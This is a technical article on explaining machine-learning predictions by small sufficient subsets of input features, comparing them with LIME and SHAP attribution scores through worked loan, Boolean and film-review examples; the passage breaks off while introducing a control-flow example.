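# Explaining a prediction by a small sufficient subset of its input features

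## What does it mean to explain a prediction by a subset of its inputs?

A subset explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is a small set of the model's inputs that is enough, by itself, to produce that prediction. Subset explanations are part of explainable AI, the study of how to make the behaviour of complicated models understandable to people. Many other methods in the field instead give every input a number for how much it contributed.

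*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a small rule-based model that approves a loan for anyone who meets at least one of three conditions: being over 20 and borrowing for education, having a credit score above 700, or having more than 50,000 in the bank. The model approves a 30-year-old applicant who is borrowing for education and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000.

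Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain the approval by assigning each feature a share of it: 5/12 to credit score, 5/12 to bank balance, 1/12 to age and 1/12 to purpose. These shares come from comparing the applicant with someone who fails every condition (aged 18, buying a car, credit score 600, balance 10,000). A subset explanation gives only the applicant's credit score of 750, because the model approves anyone with that score, whatever their age, purpose and balance.

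The bank balance alone would also have been sufficient to determine the prediction, and so would age and purpose together. Age and purpose are sufficient as a pair even though they have the two lowest numbers of the four features, so the two kinds of explanation give different information.

A model $f$ takes an input $x$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a table column, a word, a pixel or an image patch. The features in an explanation may differ from the quantities that the model computes with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) notes that a text classifier can work on word embeddings, which are long vectors of numbers that a reader can't interpret, while the explanation treats each word as present or absent.

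An attribution score is a number meant to measure how much a feature contributed to the prediction. A subset explanation instead gives a set of features, with their values, as the reason for the prediction. The set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only those values are fixed. This claim is incomplete without a specified filler, which is what replaces the values of the other features. The loan example used the strictest filler, requiring the prediction to hold for every allowed value of the other features. A fixed baseline or random draws give weaker kinds of sufficiency. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) write $x_S$ for the input with its original values on the set $S$ and baseline values elsewhere. They also note that a list of scores doesn't provide a way to compute a prediction. The common workaround is to use the scores to choose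 $S$ and then run the model on $x_S$.

### One input or the whole dataset

Traditional feature selection picks one set of useful features for an entire labelled dataset. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) proposed instancewise feature selection, where the set may change from one input to the next. Treviso and Martins (2020) note in *The Explanation Game* that traditional methods select features during training and permanently discard the rest, whereas explanation methods select them at run time, so a feature that is irrelevant to one input can still matter for another.

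The gap is as large as possible in the loan model, where one feature is enough for this applicant but all four are needed to cover every applicant, since each determines the prediction for at least one applicant. Chen, Song and colleagues built a synthetic dataset around the same effect. It has ten features, and the sign of the first, a control-flow feature, roughly determines whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 produce the label. Any one input therefore needs five features, while a single set for the whole dataset needs nine.

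A single set of features can also explain a trained model as a whole, which is different from selecting features before training. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) look for a small set of features such that two random inputs that agree on the set will probably get the same label from the model. In their loan example, income is enough to explain why the model rejected one applicant. Income alone is a poor explanation across all applicants because the outcome depends on how income combines with the debt-to-income ratio, so the pair is a better global explanation.

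### Scores from LIME and SHAP

The standard picture of attribution scores still comes from two methods, both about a decade old. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple one. It makes many copies of the input (5,000 in one of the paper's examples), removes random words or greys out random image patches in each, and runs the model on every copy. Copies that resemble the original get more weight. LIME then picks at most $K$ features using the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and fits a linear function of those features to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients of this function are the attribution scores. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, with sneezing and headache counting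 towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. The formula is a sum with no term for what two features do jointly, so the individual scores have to include any joint effect.

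Their own method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), distributes joint effects by averaging. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is how much the output changes when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when $i$ is added, if the features are added one by one in random order.

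In the loan example, approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0. Adding the credit score changes the output from 0 to 1 only if the features already present are not enough for approval, which happens when no features are present, when only age is, or when only purpose is. These cases have weights 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12, so the credit score gets 5/12. Bank balance gets 5/12 by the same reasoning. Age changes the output only when purpose is the only feature already present, so it gets 1/12, and purpose likewise gets 1/12. The four values sum to 1, which is the difference between approving this applicant and refusing the comparison applicant.

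That last property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is one of three they require. The second is that a missing feature scores zero, and the third is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that the Shapley value is the only additive explanation with all three. Computing it exactly is slow because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so they also gave approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, is a linear regression much like LIME's with a particular choice of weights.

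Scores and subsets are more closely related than the loan example suggests. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) showed that $v(S)$ measures how sufficient $S$ is. When a yes-or-no model has output yes, $v(S)$ is the probability that it still outputs yes if the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest vary at random. A feature's Shapley value averages the change in $v(S)$ from adding that feature, over all the subsets it could join, whereas a subset explanation is one subset for which $v(S)$ is high.

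### Explaining the model or explaining the data

A model trained on four features usually cannot run on two, so computing $v(S)$ requires filling in values for the missing features, and the right way to do that depends on what is being explained. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the known features, but often estimate it by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent draws suit a user who wants to understand the model, while draws that preserve the correlations in the data suit a user who wants to understand the world the data came from.

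Their experiments support each half of the argument. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet it received a nonzero score when the filler preserved correlations, because it is correlated with features the model uses. A score like that would be bad advice for a rejected borrower, since changing a feature the model doesn't use would not by itself change the prediction. On data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they ranked each applicant's features by score and reset the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws than with the ranking from correlated draws. The test favours fidelity to the model by design, since it measures the model's own output, but borrowers care about that output too.

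The ranking reversed in a gene-discovery task, where they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, using real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, and fitted a sparse linear model. Scores that respected correlations recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranked list. A sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others, which a biologist would not want to miss. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, likewise treat both kinds of score as valid explanations for different users, and split the Shapley value so that a user can have both.

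The same ambiguity applies to subsets. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines the goal of per-input selection as finding a minimal set of features that gives the same distribution over labels as the full input. That distribution can come from the population or from a trained model. Suppose a model uses only income, and spending tracks income perfectly in the data. Spending alone is then enough to predict the model's output for any real customer, but it is wrong as an account of how the model works, because the model doesn't use spending.

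### From scores to a subset

Feature scores can easily be turned into a subset by ranking the features and keeping the top $k$. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses this rule and also an adaptive one, which keeps the highest-ranked features until they account for a chosen fraction of the total score. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, treat attribution as scoring the features and then returning a small subset, and they consider an attribution method suspect if it cannot return a correct subset.

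For some models the top-$k$ rule is exactly right. If the model is linear and the filler is a fixed baseline, each feature adds its own score to the output regardless of the company it keeps, so the $k$ highest scores give the highest output that any $k$ features can reach. (Ranking by absolute value, which is common, can spoil even this, since it may let in a feature that counts against the prediction.)

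The guarantee no longer holds when features interact. Suppose a lender requires one proof of means, either a high salary or large savings, and one proof of reliability, which can be a long credit history, a guarantor or a home. An applicant who has all five gets the loan. Relative to a comparison applicant who has none of them, the Shapley formula gives salary and savings 3/10 each and the three proofs of reliability 2/15 each. But if we keep only the top two features, salary and savings, the lender refuses the loan because the applicant has no proof of reliability. Salary and a guarantor would have been enough, even though they hold only about 43 percent of the total score, compared with 60 percent for salary and savings.

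This happens because each score averages over all the groups a feature might join. Salary and savings both score highly because either can complete many different groups, but once a group contains one, adding the other contributes nothing. A ranking of individual features does not show which of them duplicate each other. LIME's limit of $K$ features does not solve this problem, because the procedure does not check whether the listed features are sufficient for the prediction on their own.

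This failure is easy to measure. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines the usual metric, top-$k$ sufficiency, as the model's output for the predicted class on the full input minus its output for that class when only the $k$ highest-scored features remain. A value of zero means the output did not change. For the lender above, the value is 1, the worst possible.

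The gap also appears in real models. Watson and colleagues took two ensembles of decision trees, one trained on German credit records and the other on spam emails. For each size from one to nine, they compared SHAP's top features with the most sufficient subset of that size. SHAP's features could hardly have done better than that subset, since the search optimised sufficiency directly, but they could have matched it. On average, they were less sufficient at every size.

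Scores do not identify the subset responsible for a prediction, but they can still be a good starting point. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) adds a separate step that uses scores to find a minimal subset that preserves the prediction. This step relies on conformal prediction, a statistical technique for keeping an error rate below a chosen limit.

Methods that directly seek a sufficient subset do so by searching, proving or learning. Search methods try candidate subsets on the trained model. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time until random samples show that the prediction holds often enough. Proof methods establish that no permitted change to the other features can alter the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) starts with all the features and discards each one that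 a formal check shows is unnecessary. Learning methods train a network to select features for any input. Chen, Song and colleagues did this in 2018, as does *Hide&Seek*, which trains one network to select features and another to predict from the selection.

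## When is a subset enough for the prediction?

Whether a subset counts as sufficient depends on the filler, meaning the values that replace the features outside the subset. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts existing tests of sufficiency by whether the filler is a fixed baseline, random draws, or every value in some region.

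A very small model shows how much these tests can disagree. It has three features, each 0 or 1, and computes

$$f(x) = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$$

The output is 1 for five of the eight possible inputs. Wherever the filler is random, each missing feature is a fair coin flip.

### Three tests of sufficiency

The set $S$ contains the features that keep their values, and $\bar S$ contains all the others. From here on, $x_S$ means only the values of $x$ on $S$, with no filler, and $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes its values on $S$ from $x$ and its values on $\bar S$ from another input $z$. A classifier gives each class $j$ a score $f(x)_j$ and predicts the class with the highest score, $\arg\max_j f(x)_j$.

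With a fixed baseline $z$, the set $S$ is sufficient if

$$\arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

When a fixed baseline fills in the features outside the subset, one run of the model shows whether the subset is sufficient, but only for that baseline. Take the input (1,1,1), where the output is 1. Keeping feature 1 and filling the rest with zeros gives (1,0,0), where the output is 0, so feature 1 is not sufficient. With an all-one baseline, even the empty set is sufficient, because the filler reproduces the input. A similar problem arises when a single baseline is used for a whole dataset, because it will resemble some of the inputs. If the baseline for images is black, for example, black pixels are never needed in a sufficient subset, because filling them in leaves them unchanged.

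A baseline can also hide which features a model uses. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give the example of a model that outputs 1 only if $x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 1. At (1,1,1) with an all-zero baseline, the difference is always -1, 0 or 1, whichever features keep their values. The output never changes, so it can't be used to distinguish features 1 and 2 from feature 3, which the model ignores.

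With random draws from a distribution $D$, the set is sufficient if the prediction survives often enough:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the tolerated failure rate, though some papers use it for the required probability. At (1,1,1), fixing only feature 1 leaves four equally likely completions, three of which give output 1. Feature 1 is therefore sufficient at $\delta = 0.25$ but not at $\delta = 0.1$.

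The strictest test requires the prediction to hold for every filler in a region:

$$\forall z \in B_p^{\epsilon}(x): \quad \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

The region $B_p^{\epsilon}(x)$ contains all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $p$ determines how to measure the distance. If the region is the whole input space, the test is the same as in the loan example. The table compares the tests at (1,1,1), with all eight inputs as the region.

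| Features kept | All-zero baseline | All-one baseline | Probability with random bits | Every filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | passes | 5/8 | fails |
| 1 | fails | passes | 3/4 | fails |
| 3 | passes | passes | 1 | passes |
| 1 and 2 | passes | passes | 1 | passes |

If a subset preserves the prediction for all values of the other features within a region, it also does so for any baseline in that region, and with probability 1 under any distribution confined to it. It may still fail outside the region. Bassan, Eliav and Gur used three search methods to find subsets for a network that classifies handwritten digits, then tested the subsets with an adversarial search, random values and a fixed baseline. For subsets found by Anchors, the prediction stayed the same in 97.5 percent of cases under an adversarial search over small changes to the other pixels (at most 0.12 each), and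 in 91 percent when those pixels were uniformly random. When the other pixels were all set to zero, it stayed the same in only 16 percent of cases, and the best of the three methods reached 46 percent. The small region is a lenient test because the digit stays visible whichever pixels the subset contains. An adversarial search can also miss a change that would alter the prediction, so passing it doesn't prove that the subset is sufficient within the region.

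The filler affects how large a subset has to be, and random filler can require a smaller or larger subset than a fixed filler. The same researchers trained networks that output a sufficient subset along with each prediction. For digits, the subsets averaged 24 percent of the pixels when the filler was zeros and 0.65 percent when it was random pixels. For film reviews, they averaged 29 percent of the text when the filler was a mask token (the placeholder that the language model BERT learned to treat as a missing word) and 50 percent when it was random words. The researchers suggest that random words are a harder test because some of them push the prediction toward the opposite verdict. Each filler had its own network, so these sizes also reflect differences in training.

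The strict test requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the features outside the subset take. It suits safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter, but it usually makes the explanation longer. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) points out that an absolute guarantee often requires a subset with many features, and that some of the inputs it has to cover are improbable or even impossible.

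### Sufficiency as a statement about the data

Under the statistical definition mentioned earlier, the subset must give the same distribution over the label $y$ as the full input:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x)$$

Sufficiency requires more than keeping the same most likely label. If the full input makes a label 90 percent likely and the subset makes it 60 percent likely, the subset is not sufficient, even though that label is still the most likely one.

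*Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) states that one set $S$ satisfies the equation for all inputs exactly when $I(X;Y) = I(X_S;Y)$, that is, when the subset carries as much information about the label as all the features do. *MinShap* (2026) expresses the same condition as conditional independence, meaning that once $X_S$ is known, the other features provide no further information about $Y$. An explanation of one prediction needs the equation to hold only at that input.

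Suppose the label in the Boolean example is the model's output. If the bits are independent and fair, a set is statistically sufficient when fixing its features preserves the prediction with probability 1, so the sufficient sets at (1,1,1) are the same as under the strict test. If feature 3 always equaled feature 1 in the data, feature 1 alone would be sufficient, as spending was when it tracked income.

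The empty set can satisfy the equation even when several features have a strong effect, because their effects can cancel. This happens if some features raise the probability of a label, others lower it, and the result equals the average over the dataset.

Wang and colleagues compare two ways to measure sufficiency when the filler follows the data distribution. The same-decision probability is the chance that the model's yes-or-no decision stays the same. The expected prediction is the average of the model's output probability. They prefer the average because the same-decision probability treats an output just above the decision threshold like an output of 0.99, a difference that matters to a doctor judging the odds of cancer. A high average also guarantees a high same-decision probability. If the model says yes at or above a threshold $T$, and its output can't exceed $U$ once the features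 in $S$ are fixed, then

$$\text{same-decision probability} > \frac{\text{expected prediction} - T}{U - T}$$

Fillers that change the decision give outputs below $T$, and the others give at most $U$, so the average output can be high only if most fillers keep the decision. With $T = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and an expected prediction of 0.9, more than 80 percent of fillers keep it.

### Subset-minimal and smallest

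The full set of features is always sufficient, so a useful definition must also exclude unnecessary features. A sufficient subset is subset-minimal if removing one or more of its features always makes it insufficient. It is smallest if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. At (1,1,1), under the strict test, {3} and {1,2} are both subset-minimal, and {3} is the smallest. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the same function, with the features renumbered, to show that a subset-minimal subset need not be smallest. A smallest subset is always subset-minimal. Smallest subsets are usually much harder to compute than subset-minimal ones.

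Even the smallest sufficient subset may not be unique. For example, if the prediction is a majority vote over 11 yes-or-no features and all of them are yes, any six guarantee the outcome and no five do, so there are 462 smallest sufficient subsets.

Afchar and colleagues prove that, under the strict test, adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, because fixing more features can only reduce the inputs the test has to cover. This makes it easy to check whether a sufficient set is subset-minimal, because if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be either.

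Neither of the weaker tests has this property. At (1,1,0) the model outputs 1. If all three features are random, the output is still 1 with probability 5/8. If feature 3 keeps its value of 0, the output is 1 only when features 1 and 2 are both 1, which has probability 1/4. At a required probability of 0.6, the empty set is therefore sufficient but {3} is not. The same is true with the fixed baseline (0,0,1), where the empty set gives output 1 and keeping feature 3 gives output 0. This happens because feature 3's value of 0 counts against the prediction.

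An algorithm that removes features one at a time can stop too early, because removing one feature may lower the probability of preserving the prediction while removing several raises it again. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a decision tree that has three features and outputs 1 unless exactly two of them are 1. At (1,1,1), keeping all three features preserves the prediction with probability 1. Making any one of them random lowers this to 1/2, but making all three random gives 5/8. If the required probability is 5/8, the algorithm stops immediately and returns all three features, even though the empty set is enough.

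One remedy is to require that a set stay sufficient whichever features are added to it. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) call such a set super sufficient in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. At (1,1,0), feature 1 alone keeps the prediction with probability 3/4, but adding feature 3 lowers that to 1/2. If the required probability is 0.6, {1} is therefore sufficient but not super sufficient, whereas {1,2} is super sufficient.

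The problem also disappears when the explanation is about the whole model. Bassan, Huang and Katz average the probability of keeping the prediction over all inputs, and prove that adding a feature never lowers this average. For a yes-or-no model and a yes-or-no feature, with the values on $S$ already known, the gain from adding the feature is

$$2 P_1 P_0 (g_1 - g_0)^2$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities that the new feature is 1 or 0, and $g_1$ and $g_0$ are the probabilities of output 1 in each case. A square can't be negative. In the Boolean example, adding feature 3 to the empty set gains $2 \cdot \frac12 \cdot \frac12 \cdot (1 - \frac14)^2 = \frac{9}{32}$, which raises the average from 17/32 to 26/32. Feature 3 hurts at (1,1,0) and helps at every other input.

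### Sufficient, necessary and contrastive

Fixing the features in a sufficient subset preserves the prediction, but we can't infer from the subset which changes would alter it. For example, at the input (1,1,1), feature 3 is enough for output 1, but changing feature 3 leaves the output at 1 because features 1 and 2 also produce it.

A contrastive subset is a set of features for which some change of values alters the prediction while all the other features stay as they are:

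$$\exists z: \quad f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \ne f(x)$$

At (1,1,1) the subset-minimal contrastive sets are {1,3} and {2,3}, since an output of 0 requires turning off feature 3 and at least one of the other two. A rejected borrower may care more about a set like this than about a sufficient one. But calling a set contrastive is a weak claim, since it requires only that some change to those features alters the output, however unusual the new values.

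Under the strict test, every contrastive subset shares a feature with every sufficient subset. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features would leave the sufficient ones fixed, and the prediction could not change. Bharti and colleagues credit Ignatiev and colleagues with the stronger result that the subset-minimal contrastive sets are exactly the minimal sets that overlap every subset-minimal sufficient set, and vice versa. In the example, the sufficient sets {3} and {1,2} therefore determine the contrastive sets {1,3} and {2,3}.

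Watson and colleagues contrast the logical meanings of "necessary" and "sufficient" with their causal meanings. In logic, if $x$ is necessary for $y$, then $y$ is sufficient for $x$, but this doesn't carry over to causes. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would produce the effect when both are absent. The probability of necessity is the chance that removing the cause would remove the effect when both are present. In the Boolean model with fair bits, setting feature 3 to 1 always turns an output of 0 into 1, so its probability of sufficiency is 1. Setting it to 0 turns an output of 1 into 0 in three of the four relevant inputs, so its probability of necessity is 3/4. Chen, Cai and colleagues combine the two probabilities into one attribution score, weighting each by how often its starting situation occurs. They treat a perturbation of the features as the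 cause and a change in the prediction as the effect.

Bharti and colleagues instead look for a subset that is both sufficient and necessary. They write $f_S(x)$ for the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest are random, so $f_\emptyset(x)$ is the average with nothing fixed. A set is sufficient if $f_S(x)$ is close to $f(x)$. It is necessary if randomising it leaves the model with nothing better than its overall average, which means that $f_{\bar S}(x)$ is close to $f_\emptyset(x)$. Measuring closeness by the absolute difference, they choose the set of at most $\tau$ features that minimises

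$$\Delta(S) = \alpha\,\bigl|f(x) - f_S(x)\bigr| + (1-\alpha)\,\bigl|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset(x)\bigr|$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives pure sufficiency, and setting it to 0 gives pure necessity. For $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, a set with $\Delta(S) = \epsilon$ misses sufficiency by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and necessity by at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

At (1,1,1) in the Boolean example, with $\alpha = 1/2$, the set {3} is perfectly sufficient. Randomising feature 3 while holding features 1 and 2 fixed still gives output 1, compared with an overall average of 5/8, so the necessity term is 3/8 and $\Delta = 3/16$. The set {1,3} is equally sufficient, but randomising it leaves only feature 2 fixed, which gives an average output of 3/4 and lowers $\Delta$ to 1/16. Among subsets of at most two features, {1,3} and {2,3} have the lowest $\Delta$, and they are also the two contrastive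 sets.

Minimising $\Delta$ also raises a lower bound on a Shapley value. Suppose a game has only two players, $S$ and $\bar S$, each counted as a single player, and its payoff is higher the closer the model's average output is to $f(x)$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the Shapley value of $S$ is at least $|f(x) - f_\emptyset(x)| - \Delta(S)$. In the example, the Shapley value equals this bound, which is 5/16 for {1,3} and 3/16 for {3}.

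One of their experiments, on a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, shows how much a sufficient subset can leave out. In the scans they show, the sufficient subset covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, since one visible bleed is enough for a positive prediction. The necessary subset covered at least part of every bleed. In one scan, masking all the bleeds lowered the model's output to about 0.64, which is also its output for the average image. The masked subset is therefore necessary by their definition, but an output of 0.64 still favours bleeding, so masking a necessary subset need not reverse the diagnosis.

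They also tested common attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, by keeping only the pixels whose scores passed a threshold. Many of these sets were sufficient, and at low thresholds some were smaller than the sets found by optimising sufficiency directly. None of the methods reliably found necessary sets. These results suggest that attribution scores are better at finding enough evidence for a prediction than at finding all of it, although the comparison covered only 20 scans and 100 photographs of faces and favours methods that optimise the measure being tested.

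In a task of predicting whether a person is smiling, the sufficient subset was the mouth. When the researchers kept the rest of the face and had an image generator redraw the mouth, it consistently drew a smile, and the model still predicted one. The necessary subset added mainly the dimples and the eyes. When the generator had to redraw all of these, it drew a smile on only about half of the faces. The generator can infer a smile from dimples and draw it back in, so the result partly reflects which facial features occur together and doesn't show that the model relies on the dimples.

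### Fillers unlike the training data

In the Boolean example, every combination of values is an ordinary input. But a review with most of its words masked is unusual, and a model that never saw such text in training may respond to it arbitrarily. A common objection to masking is that when the output changes, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unusual input caused it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trace this objection to Hooker and colleagues in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*.

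Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak. For a particular trained model, replacing the features unambiguously caused the output to change. Their objection is that the explanation misleads people, who expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to explain, such as the random starting weights and the training settings.

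Their clearest example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. But the mask token never appeared in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's output for it is arbitrary, and every explanation relies on that output.

To find out how much the filler matters, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two text classification tasks. They then removed the same randomly chosen words in five different ways and measured accuracy, so any difference came from the filler. Using the mask token worked well, and so did blocking the model's attention to the removed words. Replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did. A subset may therefore look insufficient with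 one filler and sufficient with another, for reasons unrelated to the words in it.

They make masked inputs familiar to the model by adding a copy of each training example that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same label. Accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between fillers almost vanished. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. A model that predicts labels as well as possible from randomly masked inputs outputs $p(y \mid x_S)$, so after this training, a subset that passes the baseline test is close to sufficient in the statistical sense.

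Training with masked copies also made it harder to find small subsets that keep the model confident, mainly on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. For ordinary models, a random search over subsets of the input found small sets of words that left the model 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. For models trained with masked copies, the best sets from the same search left the model 15.4 points less confident. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that words that push a model to extreme confidence are easier to find when the input is unfamiliar, so some subsets seem excellent because the model behaves erratically on them.

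Masked training helps only if one can retrain the model, and the explanation then applies to the retrained model, not the original. It also doesn't entirely remove the influence of the random starting weights. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add that random masking can delete the words that justify the label, which may make the model worse. They instead let the network learn during training which features to keep.

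The other approach is to keep the model unchanged and fill in the missing features with realistic values, drawn from their distribution given the known features. Wang and colleagues do this with probabilistic circuits, which are models of the data that can compute many conditional probabilities exactly. This makes the expected prediction efficient to compute for some classifiers, such as decision trees. The same-decision probability is much harder to compute. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even if both the classifier and the model of the data are naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class.

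Bassan, Huang and Katz list other sources of realistic fillers, including resampling similar rows of a dataset and generative models such as diffusion models. Each can introduce its own errors, and Bharti and colleagues note that only the true conditional distribution supports the statistical reading of their results. Learning that distribution takes a lot of computation and data when there are many features. Using only rows that match the known values exactly avoids the modelling, but it can make a subset pass the test automatically. This happens to age and income if just one borrower in the dataset has a particular combination of the two, because that borrower is the only filler.

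Realistic fillers did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues. One of their five methods used a language model to propose plausible replacements for the missing words and averaged the classifier's output over them. Its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points below that of the best method, and it was too slow to use during training. A likely reason for the low accuracy is that a plausible replacement gives the classifier new evidence. If the missing word in a film review is "wonderful", "dull" fits the sentence just as well but points to the opposite sentiment.

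## What does a subset show that scores do not, and what does it hide?

The Boolean model $f(x) = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, whose subset-minimal sufficient subsets at (1,1,1) are {3} and {1,2} under the strict test, is small enough to compare the two kinds of explanation in full. With fair coin flips as the filler, the average output $v(S)$ is 5/8 for the empty set, 3/4 for feature 1 or feature 2 alone, and 1 for every other set. The Shapley formula therefore gives

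$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac34 - \tfrac58\right) + \tfrac16\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) = \tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$$

$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13\left(1 - \tfrac58\right) + \tfrac16\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) + \tfrac16\left(1 - \tfrac34\right) = \tfrac5{24} \approx 0.208$$

Feature 3's first place makes sense, since it guarantees the output alone. But the ranking doesn't show that features 1 and 2 together also guarantee it. The model $g(x) = x_3 \text{ AND } (x_1 \text{ OR } x_2)$ has Shapley values of 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24 at (1,1,1), so features 1 and 2 have the same scores as before and feature 3 again ranks first. In $g$, however, fixing features 1 and 2 leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, and fixing feature 3 alone doesn't guarantee the output either. The minimal sufficient subsets of $g$ are {1,3} and {2,3}.

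### Two explanations of a film review

Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, argue that a prediction can have two correct explanations that disagree. Their example is a model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. Leaving a word out here means deleting it from the review.

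| Review | Rating | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The movie was good, it was actually nice." | 0.7 | nice 0.4, good 0.3 | nice |
| "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | very, good |

In the first review, the scores don't show whether the model needs both words. A different model that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good" would produce the same scores but need both. The subset contains only "nice", which shows that the original model doesn't need both.

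In the second review, the two highest-scoring words are "good" and "nice", which together produce a rating of only 0.7. The word "very" has the lowest score, although the model can't reach 0.9 without it. The subset, however, doesn't show that "nice" matters. If someone deleted "good", the rating would fall only to 0.7, because "nice" would still be there. If they deleted "nice" as well, it would fall to 0.

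The two methods disagree because Shapley designed his formula to divide a group's earnings fairly, so it credits each member for what they would add to every smaller group. A minimal sufficient subset credits only the features the prediction still needs when all the others are dropped. Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide earnings as Shapley's formula does, using a story about three workers who together earn the highest of their individual scores, which are 5, 4 and 0. All the participants divided the 5 as 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values, even though the best worker alone would have earned all of it. Camburu and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee's paper reports neither the number of participants nor their instructions.

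They suggest using both explanations. For the first review, the two together show that "nice" is enough for the prediction and that the model also responds to "good", even though it is redundant here.

### Relevant features with a score of zero

Other researchers think the scores are wrong. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient subset under the strict test, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature also belongs to no minimal contrastive subset, because of the link between sufficient and contrastive subsets. They argue that a sensible score should be zero for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones, and that Shapley values fail both requirements.

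Their example is a model with a control-flow feature:

$$h(x) = (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } (\text{NOT } x_1 \text{ AND } x_3)$$

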